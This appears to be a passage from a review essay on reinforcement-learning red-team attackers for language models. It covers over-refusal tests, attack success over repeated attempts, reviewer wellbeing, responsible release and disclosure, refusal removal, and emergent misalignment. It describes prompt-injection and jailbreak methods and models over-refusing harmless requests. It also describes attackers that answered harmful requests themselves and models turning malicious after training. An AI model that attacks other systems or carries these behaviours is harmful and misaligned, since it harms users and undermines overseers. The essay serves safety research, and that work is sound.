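The version with the fewest harmful replies refuses almost half the harmless WildJailbreak requests. It seems to have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Judged on XSTest alone, it would have looked like the best version. By contrast, LLM-LAT, which trains the target against changes to its activations, answers most of the harmless WildJailbreak requests but almost none of the XSTest questions. A developer who relies on one over-refusal test can therefore miss a severe problem.

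The reward in Self-RedTeam penalises refusals of harmless requests, but the table shows that some versions still over-refused. Private reasoning and training on ordinary conversation both reduced over-refusal in Llama but increased harmful replies. Private reasoning made little difference to over-refusal in Qwen2.5-14B.

OpenAI reports that robustness training did not affect GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities and that the company used dedicated tests to check for over-refusal, but its announcement gives no figures for those tests. Tests for over-refusal in an agent would need to include cases where the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the installation steps for a program. An agent that ignored all instructions in files would resist injections very well but fail these cases.

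### Repeated attempts

A low attack success rate may give little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's indirect injections succeed against GPT-5.6 in below 4% of attempts. If the rate is 3.8% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.962^100, or about 98%. Direct injections succeed in 0.05% of attempts, so under the same assumption the chance is about 5% after 100 attempts and 50% after about 1,400.

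Real attempts are not independent, partly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If GPT-Red succeeded 38% of the time in a tenth of scenarios and never in the rest, its average would still be 3.8%. At least one of a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed in each vulnerable scenario, but the chance of a success in a scenario picked at random would be 10%, not 98%. This chance is always lower when success rates differ between scenarios than when every scenario has the average rate.

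Attempts at the same scenario also affect one another. If an attacker keeps rewording one idea, it may fail a hundred times for the same reason. Learning from each failure can produce better results than independent attempts would, as OpenAI found when it let an attacker revise its work. A company that notices the attempts can also block the account or change its defences before the hundredth attempt.

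The 4% also depends on what counts as one attempt. GPT-Red may test many drafts on the target before it submits an attack, and only submitted attacks count. Someone who sends a single untested message should succeed less often. To find out how well a target resists persistent attackers, a developer has to measure the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and state how many queries each attempt includes.

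## The offensive text the training produces, and the people who read it

A developer who counts how often a target fails within 1, 10 or 100 attempts ends up with a record of every failure. That record is dull if the attacker's goal was a wrong tool call, but if the attacker was rewarded for offensive replies, it is full of insults, sexual remarks and discriminatory jokes. Content moderators deal with offensive text that other people have already posted, whereas an attacker policy makes the target write more. Training increases the amount of offensive text per attempt, which is roughly what the expected reward measures.

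### The volume

Perez and colleagues tested their untrained attacker on half a million questions and each trained attacker on only 2,598, but the success rates show what runs of equal size would produce. The last column assumes that a reader spends 20 seconds on each reply.

| Source of 500,000 questions | Offensive replies, as a share | Offensive replies | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 18,444 | 102 hours |
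| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.4 | 13.9% | about 69,500 | 386 hours |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.35 | 27.7% | about 138,500 | 769 hours |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.3 | 42.3% | about 211,500 | 1,175 hours |

One person working 40 hours a week would need about 29 weeks to read the last batch. Most of that time would be wasted, because that attacker mainly reworded a single question.

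The way a researcher checks a run also affects how offensive the text they read will be. The logarithmic reward favoured flagrant replies, so anyone who sorts the replies by score and reads from the top will probably see the worst ones first.

The attacker's own questions can be offensive too. Perez and colleagues found that 2.3% of the untrained attacker's questions were offensive, compared with up to 19% after reinforcement learning and 36% of those written by paid human attackers. At 19%, half a million questions would include 95,000 offensive ones. The reward did not directly favour or penalise offensive questions, but a rude question is an easy way to get a rude answer. Rude questions are also less informative than innocent ones that draw an insult, because any user could ask an innocent question. A reward that favours mild questions, like Belaire and colleagues', discourages rude ones.

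Longer conversations produce more offensive text. Perez and colleagues generated dialogues of up to eight turns per speaker and found that the share of offensive replies tended to rise as an adversarial dialogue went on. A reply was more likely to be offensive when more of the earlier replies had been. A trainer can therefore avoid a lot of offensive text by ending each episode at the first offensive reply, but will then learn nothing about how the target behaves after that.

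### People who attack models by hand

Early evidence on how this work affects people was reassuring. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. The instructions warned them about sensitive content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. In surveys and informal feedback, the workers said they enjoyed the task and reported no significant negative emotions.

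However, about 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Workers who disliked the task could stop, so those who did most of it probably minded it least. The result is weak evidence about employees who have to keep going.

Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 content workers in 2023, nine of whom did red teaming, and interviewed 22, seven of whom did. Some described *moral injury*, the guilt or shame that comes from doing or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors wrote. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the better people were at making a model produce harmful text, the worse they could feel about themselves.

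Survey respondents also reported milder effects than the interviewees did. On average they rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse among people with more hours of exposure per week (a correlation of 0.36) and longer unbroken stretches of exposure (0.43). Even the stronger correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in sleep, and a single survey can't establish cause and effect. Nine red-teamers are too few to say much about red teaming in particular.

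*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming carries a risk that moderation doesn't, because a red-teamer plays the malicious user and helps create the harmful text. The evidence is mostly by analogy with other work. In one experiment it cites, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the character wasn't real. The response was weaker when they communicated with the character only by text.

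Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) report the most direct measurements in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 South Korean students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom a common stereotype portrays as less able. Each participant had 45 minutes to make a chatbot express that stereotype. Together, the participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

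Distress rose sharply, by about 1.1 standard deviations of the individual changes, and negative emotion rose by about 1.0. Participants also became more conscious of stigma. Their esteem for their group fell, though that result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several the researchers tested. Personal self-esteem and positive emotion did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants because they reacted strongly, for example with a pounding heart or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 said 45 minutes was too short, and many felt they were protecting others like themselves.

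The study had no control group, so some of the change may come from doing a hard task while under observation. Because the researchers took the second set of measurements straight after the task, they can't show whether the distress lasted. On the other hand, they had excluded seven applicants who showed possible signs of trauma, so a less carefully screened group might have reacted worse.

### People who only read it

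Reviewing an automated attacker's output is closer to content moderation, on which there is more evidence. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports a survey of moderators at one company, 80% of whom responded. In this survey and an earlier one, between a quarter and a third of moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress, and between a third and a half had scores suggesting clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content every day reported more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one case of post-traumatic stress disorder linked to the work.

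These figures probably overstate the risk to a person who reads chatbot replies. Moderators may spend most of a working week watching videos of real violence, while a chatbot's insults don't show a real victim. Red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey worked with harmful content for a median of 15 hours a week, whereas most of the whole sample did so for 30 to 40 hours. But a trained attacker could easily produce enough text to take up a moderator's full working week, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem (2024)* notes that there was still little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming.

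A trained attacker model spares everyone on a red team the burden of inventing attacks. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that sending prompts from a prepared list was reassuring because the ideas were not their own. If moral injury comes mainly from inventing attacks, automation could reduce it considerably, though no study has compared people who write attacks with people who only review a model's attacks.

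### Which protections have evidence

Researchers have recommended many more protections than they have tested. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators whose employer, TaskUs, offered resilience training during paid hours. On a scale from 10 to 50, average secondary trauma was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after about a year. Burnout rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.0, although the abstract lists it among the measures that declined.

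The flat scores do not establish that the work is harmless. TaskUs employees ran the study, it had no comparison group, and 180 of the 311 moderators did not complete the last survey. The published averages imply that these 180 began with higher trauma scores than the others, about 21.8 compared with 20.2. If those who were struggling left, the average for those who remained would look stable even if the work was harming people.

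Kim and colleagues used an unusually full set of protections. They warned applicants in the advertisement, screened them for signs of trauma, asked for consent a second time before starting, and promised full payment to anyone who stopped early. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Afterwards, participants received a breathing exercise, a debriefing and an offer of free counselling. The precautions are sensible, but the study does not test them, because every participant received them and the last measurements came before the breathing exercise.

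Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers borrow two practices from actors: *de-roling*, a routine for leaving a character behind after a performance, and regular meetings to talk about how the role felt. They also suggest varied assignments, as some social work managers arrange, and support staff who have done red teaming themselves. None of this has been tested on red-teamers, and plausible ideas can fail. In a study cited by Savio and colleagues, experienced moderators who saw cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks reported more stress.

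All nine red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five had used it.

### Harm to the people the text is about

Offensive text can also harm the people it describes. Perez and colleagues deliberately produced such text to find out whether their chatbot insulted some groups more than others. Their attacker model generated 10,000 group names from a list of 31 protected groups. It also used 20 offensive questions that people had written to generate 100,000 question templates with a blank for the group's name. Many templates contained a hateful premise about the group or a request for a joke at its expense. The researchers then filled in the names and compared how often a classifier marked the chatbot's replies as offensive for each group.

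The most effective templates drew offensive replies more than half the time, but the rate differed widely between groups. The chatbot spoke favourably of Jains and Sufi Muslims, and was often offensive about white men and other majority groups. Perez and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's hand-written prompt caused this, because it seems to have made the chatbot favour groups whose values matched those in the prompt.

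Unlike a fixed list, the test can find groups that developers would not have thought to check. It also generated insulting names for groups, and some groups that were not people, such as gnomes. Perez and colleagues recommend using it only to find possible biases for people to examine.

The classifier may be biased as well, as Perez and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the chatbot is offensive about two groups equally often, in 10% of replies, and the classifier catches every offensive reply. If it also wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies about the first group and 15% of those about the second, the measured rates will be 14.5% and 23.5%. The chatbot would appear prejudiced against the second group solely because of the classifier's bias.

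Such errors can come from the training data. If a minority's name appears there mostly in insults, a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of offence and flag neutral sentences that contain it. If the labellers did not speak a dialect and mistook its ordinary expressions for rudeness, the classifier can learn to flag that dialect.

Reinforcement learning makes this kind of error worse because it trains the attacker to produce whatever the classifier rewards. Suppose the classifier gives 0.6 to any polite reply that mentions a certain group and 0.1 to other polite replies. With a KL penalty of *β* = 0.1, the ideal policy makes polite questions about that group about 148 times as likely, relative to other polite questions, as they were before training. If the developer then trains the target to refuse the questions that scored as successful attacks, the target learns to avoid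 talking about the group. People in the group then get refusals when they ask about their own lives, even though the test was meant to protect them.

Before training, a developer can check for this without producing offensive text by putting different group names into the same harmless sentences and comparing the scores. The same check works with a harmless sentence written in several dialects.

Classifiers can also miss insults that contain no offensive words. Kim and colleagues point out that stereotypes often sound neutral or even kind, and cite research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This makes choosing reviewers difficult, because the people best able to recognise an insult to a group are its members, and Kim and colleagues' own results suggest that the work can distress them.

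### Whether unread text harms anyone

Most of the replies in a large run will never have a human reader. It is tempting to conclude that they harm no one. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. Text harms people only if somebody reads it.
2. Nobody reads the text during the run, because programs write it and score it.
3. Nobody will read it afterwards.

The first premise is largely right about insults. An insult that sits in a file until a program deletes it does not hurt anyone's feelings or lower anyone's opinion of the group it targets. Some people would say it still wrongs the group, as a cruel joke wrongs someone who never hears of it. But much of the wrong in such a joke lies in the teller's contempt and the audience's laughter, and a training run has neither. The objection is stronger against the researchers who chose the demeaning examples, though they did so to reduce such text.

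A stronger objection is that programs can act on text. If the target is an agent with access to a real email account, it may send a stranger an abusive message before any researcher sees it. Text can also become training data. Developers often want this, since they can use a target's bad replies to train it against giving them. But if somebody loses the labels or mixes up the files, the same replies can teach a model to be offensive. A model can also repeat its training text, as Perez and colleagues' chatbot did with a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in its training data.

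The second premise is true of most of the text, but in any careful experiment people have to read some of it to check the scorer. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people had to rate 6,642 replies to find that most of those the judge had labelled harmful were harmless. Each reply may also need several readers. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 attacks, the reviewers' agreement on which had succeeded was only poor to fair. Even so, checking the scorer takes far less reading than going through the whole run would.

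The third premise holds only if nobody leaks, steals or publishes the record. Ganguli and colleagues listed the risks of releasing their attacks, and most of those risks also apply to an accidental leak. Readers might be upset, someone could train a harmful model on the data, and the record might contain personal information or reveal weaknesses in products still in use. Personal information, for example, is harmless only while it stays private. When Perez and colleagues asked their chatbot 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 replies contained a phone number. Of the distinct numbers, 72 appeared exactly once in the training data, and some of these were real people's mobile numbers.

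So the argument holds for a run that has no connection to the outside world and whose record stays secure, except for the sample that people read. The number of offensive replies is a poor measure of harm, because harm depends more on how many people read the text and how it is later used. The developer is still responsible for controlling those uses.

The harm to reviewers should also be weighed against the harm to users if no one runs the test. If a chatbot gives a million replies a day and one in 10,000 is offensive, users get 100 offensive replies a day without warning. It may be reasonable for a few reviewers who have agreed to the work to read several hundred such replies in order to reduce that number.

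### Reading a sample

The simplest way to limit how much offensive text reviewers read is to have a program score every reply and have people read a random sample. By reading 400 of the 211,500 flagged replies, a reviewer can estimate the scorer's precision to within about 5 percentage points. At 20 seconds per reply, this takes a little over two hours, or under seven hours in total if three people each read the whole sample.

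A small sample can estimate averages well but often misses rare problems. If one reply in 1,000 reveals a distinct and serious type of failure, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing no example of it. The reviewer can improve the chance of finding rare problems by sorting the replies into groups before sampling. Perez and colleagues put the questions that had drawn offensive replies into 100 groups with similar wording. Reading three replies from each group would take 100 minutes and cover small groups as well as large ones, but would no longer directly estimate the average.

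They also listed the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies. Of these phrases, 37 did not occur in the collection of human attacks. They found the repeated joke from the list, which a developer can scan in minutes, and the joke could then be removed from the training data. But a list of phrases will not reveal an insinuation made in ordinary words, and neither shortcut replaces reading a sample of the replies that the classifier did not flag.

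### Masking, consent and rotation

Savio and colleagues summarise studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings without making them less efficient. The equivalent for text is to mask the worst words with a symbol. This can hide what the reviewer has to judge, because the exact word may decide whether a sentence is an insult, a quotation or a term that a group uses for itself. A reviewer could start with the masked version and reveal the word only when the judgement depends on it.

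Ganguli and colleagues let reviewers preview each conversation and skip it. This protects reviewers from the text they find hardest, but it biases the results if they skip the worst cases. Suppose 80 of 100 flagged replies are real failures and reviewers skip 20 of those. They would find 60 real failures among the 80 replies they read and estimate the scorer's precision at 75% instead of 80%. Recording the number of skipped replies at least shows how large the error could be.

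Several of the workers Zhang and colleagues interviewed had expected an easy job and found that it wasn't one, so people may need to see a mild sample of the text before they can give informed consent. They also need to be able to withdraw later. Kim and colleagues' promise of full payment made it easier to stop than a rate per finished conversation would have. But careful screening and easy withdrawal leave a team of people who tolerate offensive text well, and they may not be the best judges of how it affects others.

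Rotation limits how long each person does the work, but the total amount of reading stays the same. Red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey typically worked 1.5 unbroken hours a day. At that rate, reading the largest batch would take 783 working days, which a manager could divide among many people. If distress rises in proportion to exposure, rotation spreads the harm more evenly without reducing it. Rotation reduces the total harm only if long exposure does disproportionate damage. The link between poor sleep and long unbroken hours is weak evidence that it does, but the survey is too small to settle the question.

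Rotating reviewers can make their ratings less consistent, because newcomers may apply the rules differently. Keeping the same reviewers is also risky, because, as one worker told Zhang and colleagues, becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a person's judgement. A reviewer who has read thousands of insults may begin to pass the mild ones, which makes the check on the scorer less reliable.

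### Harmless stand-ins

Researchers can avoid most offensive text by choosing a different failure to study. For example, they could forbid a chatbot to use the word "purple", reward an attacker for getting it to use the word, and still study mode collapse or the KL penalty. A program can detect the word without error, so nobody needs to read the replies.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability (2022)*, from Redwood Research, used a stand-in that was closer to a real safety problem. A system received three sentences of a story and had to write the next one without introducing any physical injury. The researchers trained a classifier to detect sentences with injuries and then attacked it in several ways. People wrote attacks unaided or rewrote text with software tools, and a program paraphrased attacks that had already succeeded. Each round of attacks became training data for the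 classifier. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could attack the same classifier, though none of these attacks came from one.

The aim was to practise avoiding every failure, as a developer would need to do if a single one could be catastrophic. Injury in fiction is a useful substitute for a catastrophic failure because it is harmless in itself, but recognising it still requires some understanding of meaning. The data still expose readers to many descriptions of people getting hurt.

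Using a stand-in makes the experiment less realistic, because a chat model's developers have trained it at length to avoid insults, whereas a ban on "purple" exists only in its instructions. Attacks that defeat the ban may fail against the training, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the model would insult a user. A perfect scorer is also unrealistic because it removes reward hacking, one of the main problems in real runs. An experimenter can reintroduce the problem by making the scorer wrongly reward a particular harmless phrase, then check whether the attacker finds it.

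When the target is an agent, a harmless test can be much closer to a real attack. An agent that sends simulated money to the wrong simulated account has made the same wrong tool call that would lose real money. Offensive text is therefore needed mostly for testing what chatbots write, and researchers who only want to compare training methods can often choose a task that doesn't need it.

### Handling and presenting what remains

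In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) suggest that researchers who need harmful text ask what type of harm it could do, whether they sought it, and whether it affects the people it describes, those who handle it or those who publish on it. They also propose HarmCheck, a standard for documenting how a project deals with such text.

The second of those questions is useful to ask about an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers seek the target's offensive replies, because the attacker is rewarded for eliciting them, but they usually don't seek offensive questions from the attacker. A project that plans only for the replies could leave its staff unprepared for the questions. The offensive questions may also be harder to justify, because they are often unnecessary.

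Perez and colleagues open their paper with a warning, choose mild examples, leave out sexual replies and black out most digits of private phone numbers. These steps protect readers who only want to know how the method works, but they also make the results harder to check. The four replies that Hong and colleagues published as toxic were merely odd, and no one could have noticed this from a success rate alone. A paper can protect its readers and still allow such a check by printing a few randomly chosen successes, rather than the most striking ones, with the worst words masked.

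## Keeping, sharing and publishing the attacker and its attacks

A training run produces successful attacks, the attacker model that wrote them, and the code that trained the attacker, all of which other people could use. The attacks become less useful as developers fix the weaknesses they exploit, but the attacker can write new ones, and the code can train another attacker against a different target. Masking the worst words in a published attack protects readers but doesn't make the attack less useful to someone who wants to run it.

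### What outsiders could do with the method

Perez and colleagues warned in 2022 that adversaries could use language models to attack commercial ones automatically and on a large scale. An attack that extracts training data, for example, can help a competitor clone a private model.

Outsiders need only one successful attack and can reuse attacks on other models. They may also look for a kind of harm that the developer never considered. An internal attacker trained with rewards from a hate speech classifier earns nothing for eliciting misinformation, because the classifier doesn't detect it. Perez and colleagues suggest surveying possible harms widely and training classifiers on many kinds of harm.

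A leaked attacker would undercut some of the advantages that Perez and colleagues see for internal teams, such as unlimited queries and deeper access to the model. Rate limits slow down training an attacker against a commercial model but do little to stop someone who already has a trained one. If the developer trained the attacker using the target's token probabilities or reasoning traces, whoever steals it also benefits from access that outsiders don't have.

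### What developers have released

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 attacks so that others could analyse and learn from them. Crowdworkers had written the attacks against models with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The team also described its instructions, procedures and statistical methods at length, hoping this would help researchers agree on norms and technical standards for red teaming. The published attacks could help someone train an attacker, but they can't adapt to a new target as an attacker can.

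*Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft paper, is more cautious. It explains its method in detail but redacts its example attacks and releases no new datasets. The paper still benefited when the developers of SEMA, a rival method for attacks over several turns, shared their trained attackers. The Microsoft researchers could then test both methods on the same goals with the same classifier, which made the success rates much easier to compare than rates copied from two separate papers. Against GPT-4.1, their best attacker succeeded on 91.0% of the goals in one collection, compared with 84.5% for SEMA. On another collection, SEMA was slightly ahead, by 92.5% to 90.0%.

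The security firm Dreadnode was the most open. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) links to the complete code for an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses and combines known attack techniques, runs them and collects the results. The agent did not learn to attack through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI will not release GPT-Red, according to MIT Technology Review. The company also keeps it separate from the models it deploys, so that adversaries can't get hold of the malicious skills it has learned. But OpenAI has published its training method and eight randomly chosen examples of GPT-Red's prompt injections, with replies from an older model and from GPT-5.6. Some of the injections worked on GPT-5.5, which GPT-5.6 had only recently replaced as OpenAI's best model.

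### The case for openness and the case for restriction

The scientific argument for releasing an attacker is that other people can check what it does. OpenAI measured GPT-Red's performance itself, and outsiders can't run GPT-Red on a new target or draw their own sample of its successes to check whether the scorer was right.

Releasing the attacker would also help other developers defend their products. A small company that sells an AI agent can't afford a training run on the scale of GPT-Red's, but it could use the released attacker to find weaknesses in its agent and then train the agent on the results. If only the largest developers have strong attackers, their products become safer, but other developers' products may keep the same weaknesses.

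The main argument for restricting access to the attacker is that nobody can recall its weights once others have copied them. The developer then has no control over which systems people use it against. Defenders also need time to retrain their models, and some will keep running old ones, while anyone with the weights can start attacking immediately.

A common reply is that the techniques are already public. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a Dreadnode researcher, makes this argument in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. He says the main changes are in access and scale, and acknowledges that people can now do with little effort what used to require scripting skill. That concession is significant because Perez and colleagues were worried about large-scale automated attacks. The reply is also weaker for a trained attacker than for a toolkit of known techniques,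 because a trained attacker may find attacks that no one has published.

OpenAI's researchers argue that GPT-Red would be hard to copy. They worked on it for more than a year with enormous computing resources, and one of them, Chris Choquette-Choo, told MIT Technology Review that nobody could easily train such an attacker from the idea alone. If they are right, publishing the method gives away much less than publishing the weights would. But a weaker attacker can still do damage. Nellessen and Kachman's small attacker took less than two days to train and worked on some commercial models.

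Keeping GPT-Red private also did not stop other people from finding its best-known attack. Researchers with no connection to OpenAI found a very similar way to imitate a model's private reasoning, as part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says that GPT-Red found its version before the researchers first wrote about theirs.

A developer could share an attacker without publishing it, by lending it to vetted researchers or by running it on other companies' systems at their request and returning the results. This would provide much of the defensive benefit of publishing it with less risk of misuse, although the developer would decide who gets help. The case for restriction is strongest for the weights of a powerful attacker, and weaker for methods and measurements, which other researchers need to judge the developer's claims.

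### Publishing before the developer knows

In May 2026, Help Net Security reported on Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. One operator used an agent to run 674 attacks in about three hours, covering 68 harmful goals. The reported success rate was 85%, though the same language model wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

Dreadnode published some of the harmful replies word for word, including malicious code and steps for making a chemical. Dheekonda said the work was meant mainly to raise awareness and as a research demonstration, and confirmed that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publication. He also had not checked whether later versions of the model resisted the same attacks.

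In *coordinated disclosure*, the person who finds a weakness reports it privately to the developer and allows time for a fix (often about 90 days in software security) before publishing it. This gives the developer a chance to protect its users, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the report.

This procedure fits language models imperfectly. A software patch can fix a particular vulnerability, whereas retraining a model usually only makes an attack less likely to work. If the attack transfers to other models, whoever found it also has to decide which other developers to tell. Meta can't update copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so a delay would have protected fewer users than it would for a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

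Telling Meta first would not have made the harmful replies safe to publish either, because working malicious code is just as useful to a criminal after Meta fixes the model that wrote it. Readers still need some evidence that the reported successes are real, since automatic judges often count harmless replies as harmful. Dreadnode could have provided this by showing the full replies to Meta and a few independent experts, then publishing redacted extracts with the experts' verdicts.

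An attacker trained by reinforcement learning makes disclosure harder because it produces so many attacks. A developer who receives 10,000 of them needs to know how many separate weaknesses they represent and how often each attack works. Giving the developer the attacker itself, under an agreement not to share it, may be more useful because the developer can then check whether a fix also stops new variations.

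### Legal protection for testers

Someone who reports a weakness may have broken the developer's rules to find it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws in their models. It also reports that companies had suspended good-faith researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and that some researchers feared lawsuits.

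Longpre and colleagues report, based on informal discussions with others in the field, that this uncertainty leads researchers to delay their work until someone else has tried something similar, choose less sensitive subjects, or share results only with close contacts. Researchers also disagree about whether to warn a company before publication and whether to publish the prompts that worked. Companies' own access programmes help some researchers, but people with connections to a company seem more likely to be admitted.

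Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work.

The technical protection matters especially for reinforcement learning, because an attacker in training sends thousands of harmful-looking requests and improves as it goes, as a criminal's attacker would. Automated red teaming looks much like a real attack, and tools for detecting it are still underdeveloped, according to Help Net Security. A company therefore needs to know in advance which accounts belong to researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities or nonprofits could authorise accounts, or that companies could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

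Researchers who look for conventional security flaws already have more protection than those who study AI safety. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But a chatbot that gives dangerous advice may not have a security flaw in the usual sense. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but did not do the same for AI safety research.

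HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January to fill this gap. It gives organisations standard terms for authorising and protecting people who test AI systems, including those who study unintended behaviour. HackerOne's guidance on its older safe harbour for security research excludes work done for extortion and advises researchers to ask about borderline cases before they start. Researchers can rely on the new terms only with companies that have adopted them.

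### Content that testers may not generate

A company that promises not to sue a researcher still can't permit them to commit a crime. The clearest example is making sexual images of children. US federal law bans computer-generated images of this kind that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and it has no general exemption for testing AI. UK law also prohibits making such images. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce them, which suggests that testers weren't already free to do so.

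Some laws also apply to text. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 the act has expressly listed academic research as a possible excuse. A company's red team would have to rely on a different one.

Under these laws, if an attacker is rewarded when a target produces an illegal image, every success may be an offence, even if nobody looks at the image. A developer without specific authorisation has to test something else, such as whether a filter blocks the request before the model generates anything. Because legislatures are still changing these laws, a red team needs legal advice for each country it works in before it rewards an attacker for eliciting such images.

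### Attackers that refuse to attack

Most chat models learn to decline harmful requests, and a request to write an attack can look like one. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model running Dreadnode's agent sometimes refused legitimate red-team work. Strongly safety-trained models declined to write attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, and such refusals can leave the most serious harms least tested. Because of these refusals, Dreadnode used a different model for the Llama Scout test.

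Reasoning models can be especially reluctant to write attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* found that they often recognised the task as adversarial and censored themselves. One 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on almost none of the goals before training. Reinforcement learning overcame the self-censorship after about ten updates, and the finished attacker succeeded on between 71% and 79% of goals with a single message.

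Some researchers instead start with a model whose refusals have already been removed. The Microsoft team tested several and concluded that removing refusals is necessary but not enough. On one set of goals, these models succeeded 11.5% to 55% of the time, compared with 69.5% to 91% for the attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

The same results suggest that removing refusals beforehand may not be necessary. An ordinary 14-billion-parameter chat model with no attacker training succeeded on 60% of the goals with several turns and 33% with a single turn. A version of that model with refusals removed succeeded on 55% and 25.5%, respectively. Refusals were evidently not the main obstacle for this model, and removing them may have slightly damaged its other abilities.

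A model without refusals is also a hazard in itself, because anyone with access can ask it for harmful material directly. The Microsoft researchers found that attackers in multi-turn training often answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to elicit an answer from the target, and gave those outputs a score of zero. A team that uses a model without refusals needs to restrict access to it, log its use and keep it out of general-purpose tools. A team that can get adequate attacks from a standard chat model can avoid this extra risk.

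### Whether learning to attack makes a model malicious

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with deliberate security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and in models with no safety training. An attacker rewarded for deceiving other models could well develop the same problem.

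One reason to doubt that training an attacker would make it more widely misaligned is that the stated purpose of the training seems to matter. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues changed the training data so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the wider misalignment did not appear. A trainer can similarly tell an attacker that it is testing a system with the developer's permission. It is unknown whether this would still help after thousands of rewards for successful deception.

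No published study appears to have tested a trained attacker for emergent misalignment. The closest evidence is Self-RedTeam, in which Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained one model both to attack and to defend. Its replies became safer, but its training as a defender rewarded safe replies directly, so the result doesn't show what training only to attack would do. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-Red measure how well it attacks. OpenAI also mixed some of its standard training into GPT-Red's to preserve abilities such as honesty and instruction following, and this might have limited any emergent misalignment.

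Emergent misalignment may depend heavily on model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) re-examined it using more than a million responses, because the original study had asked each model only eight questions. Larger models were more severely affected (a correlation of 0.67), and the effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Most recent research attackers have 14 billion or fewer, so a reassuring test result on one of them would be little evidence about an attacker built from a frontier model.

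The same research found that models mastered their training task before they became misaligned, which suggests stopping training early. This is harder in self-play, because the target keeps improving and the attacker never finishes learning its task.

Researchers also disagree about the cause, and this affects how to test an attacker. Wang and colleagues found patterns in the model's activations that they describe as misaligned personas. One of them, a "toxic persona", influenced misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it. If this explanation is right, an attacker might acquire a generally malicious character, and its developer could look for the pattern before the behaviour appears.

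In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation. They found that a prompt drew more malicious answers the closer it was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance grew. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another.

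If Li and colleagues are right, an attacker would be most likely to misbehave on tasks that resemble attacking, such as writing a persuasive email or giving instructions to another agent. A test of only general questions could miss this, so a developer can test the model before and after training on both general questions and legitimate tasks that resemble attacks.

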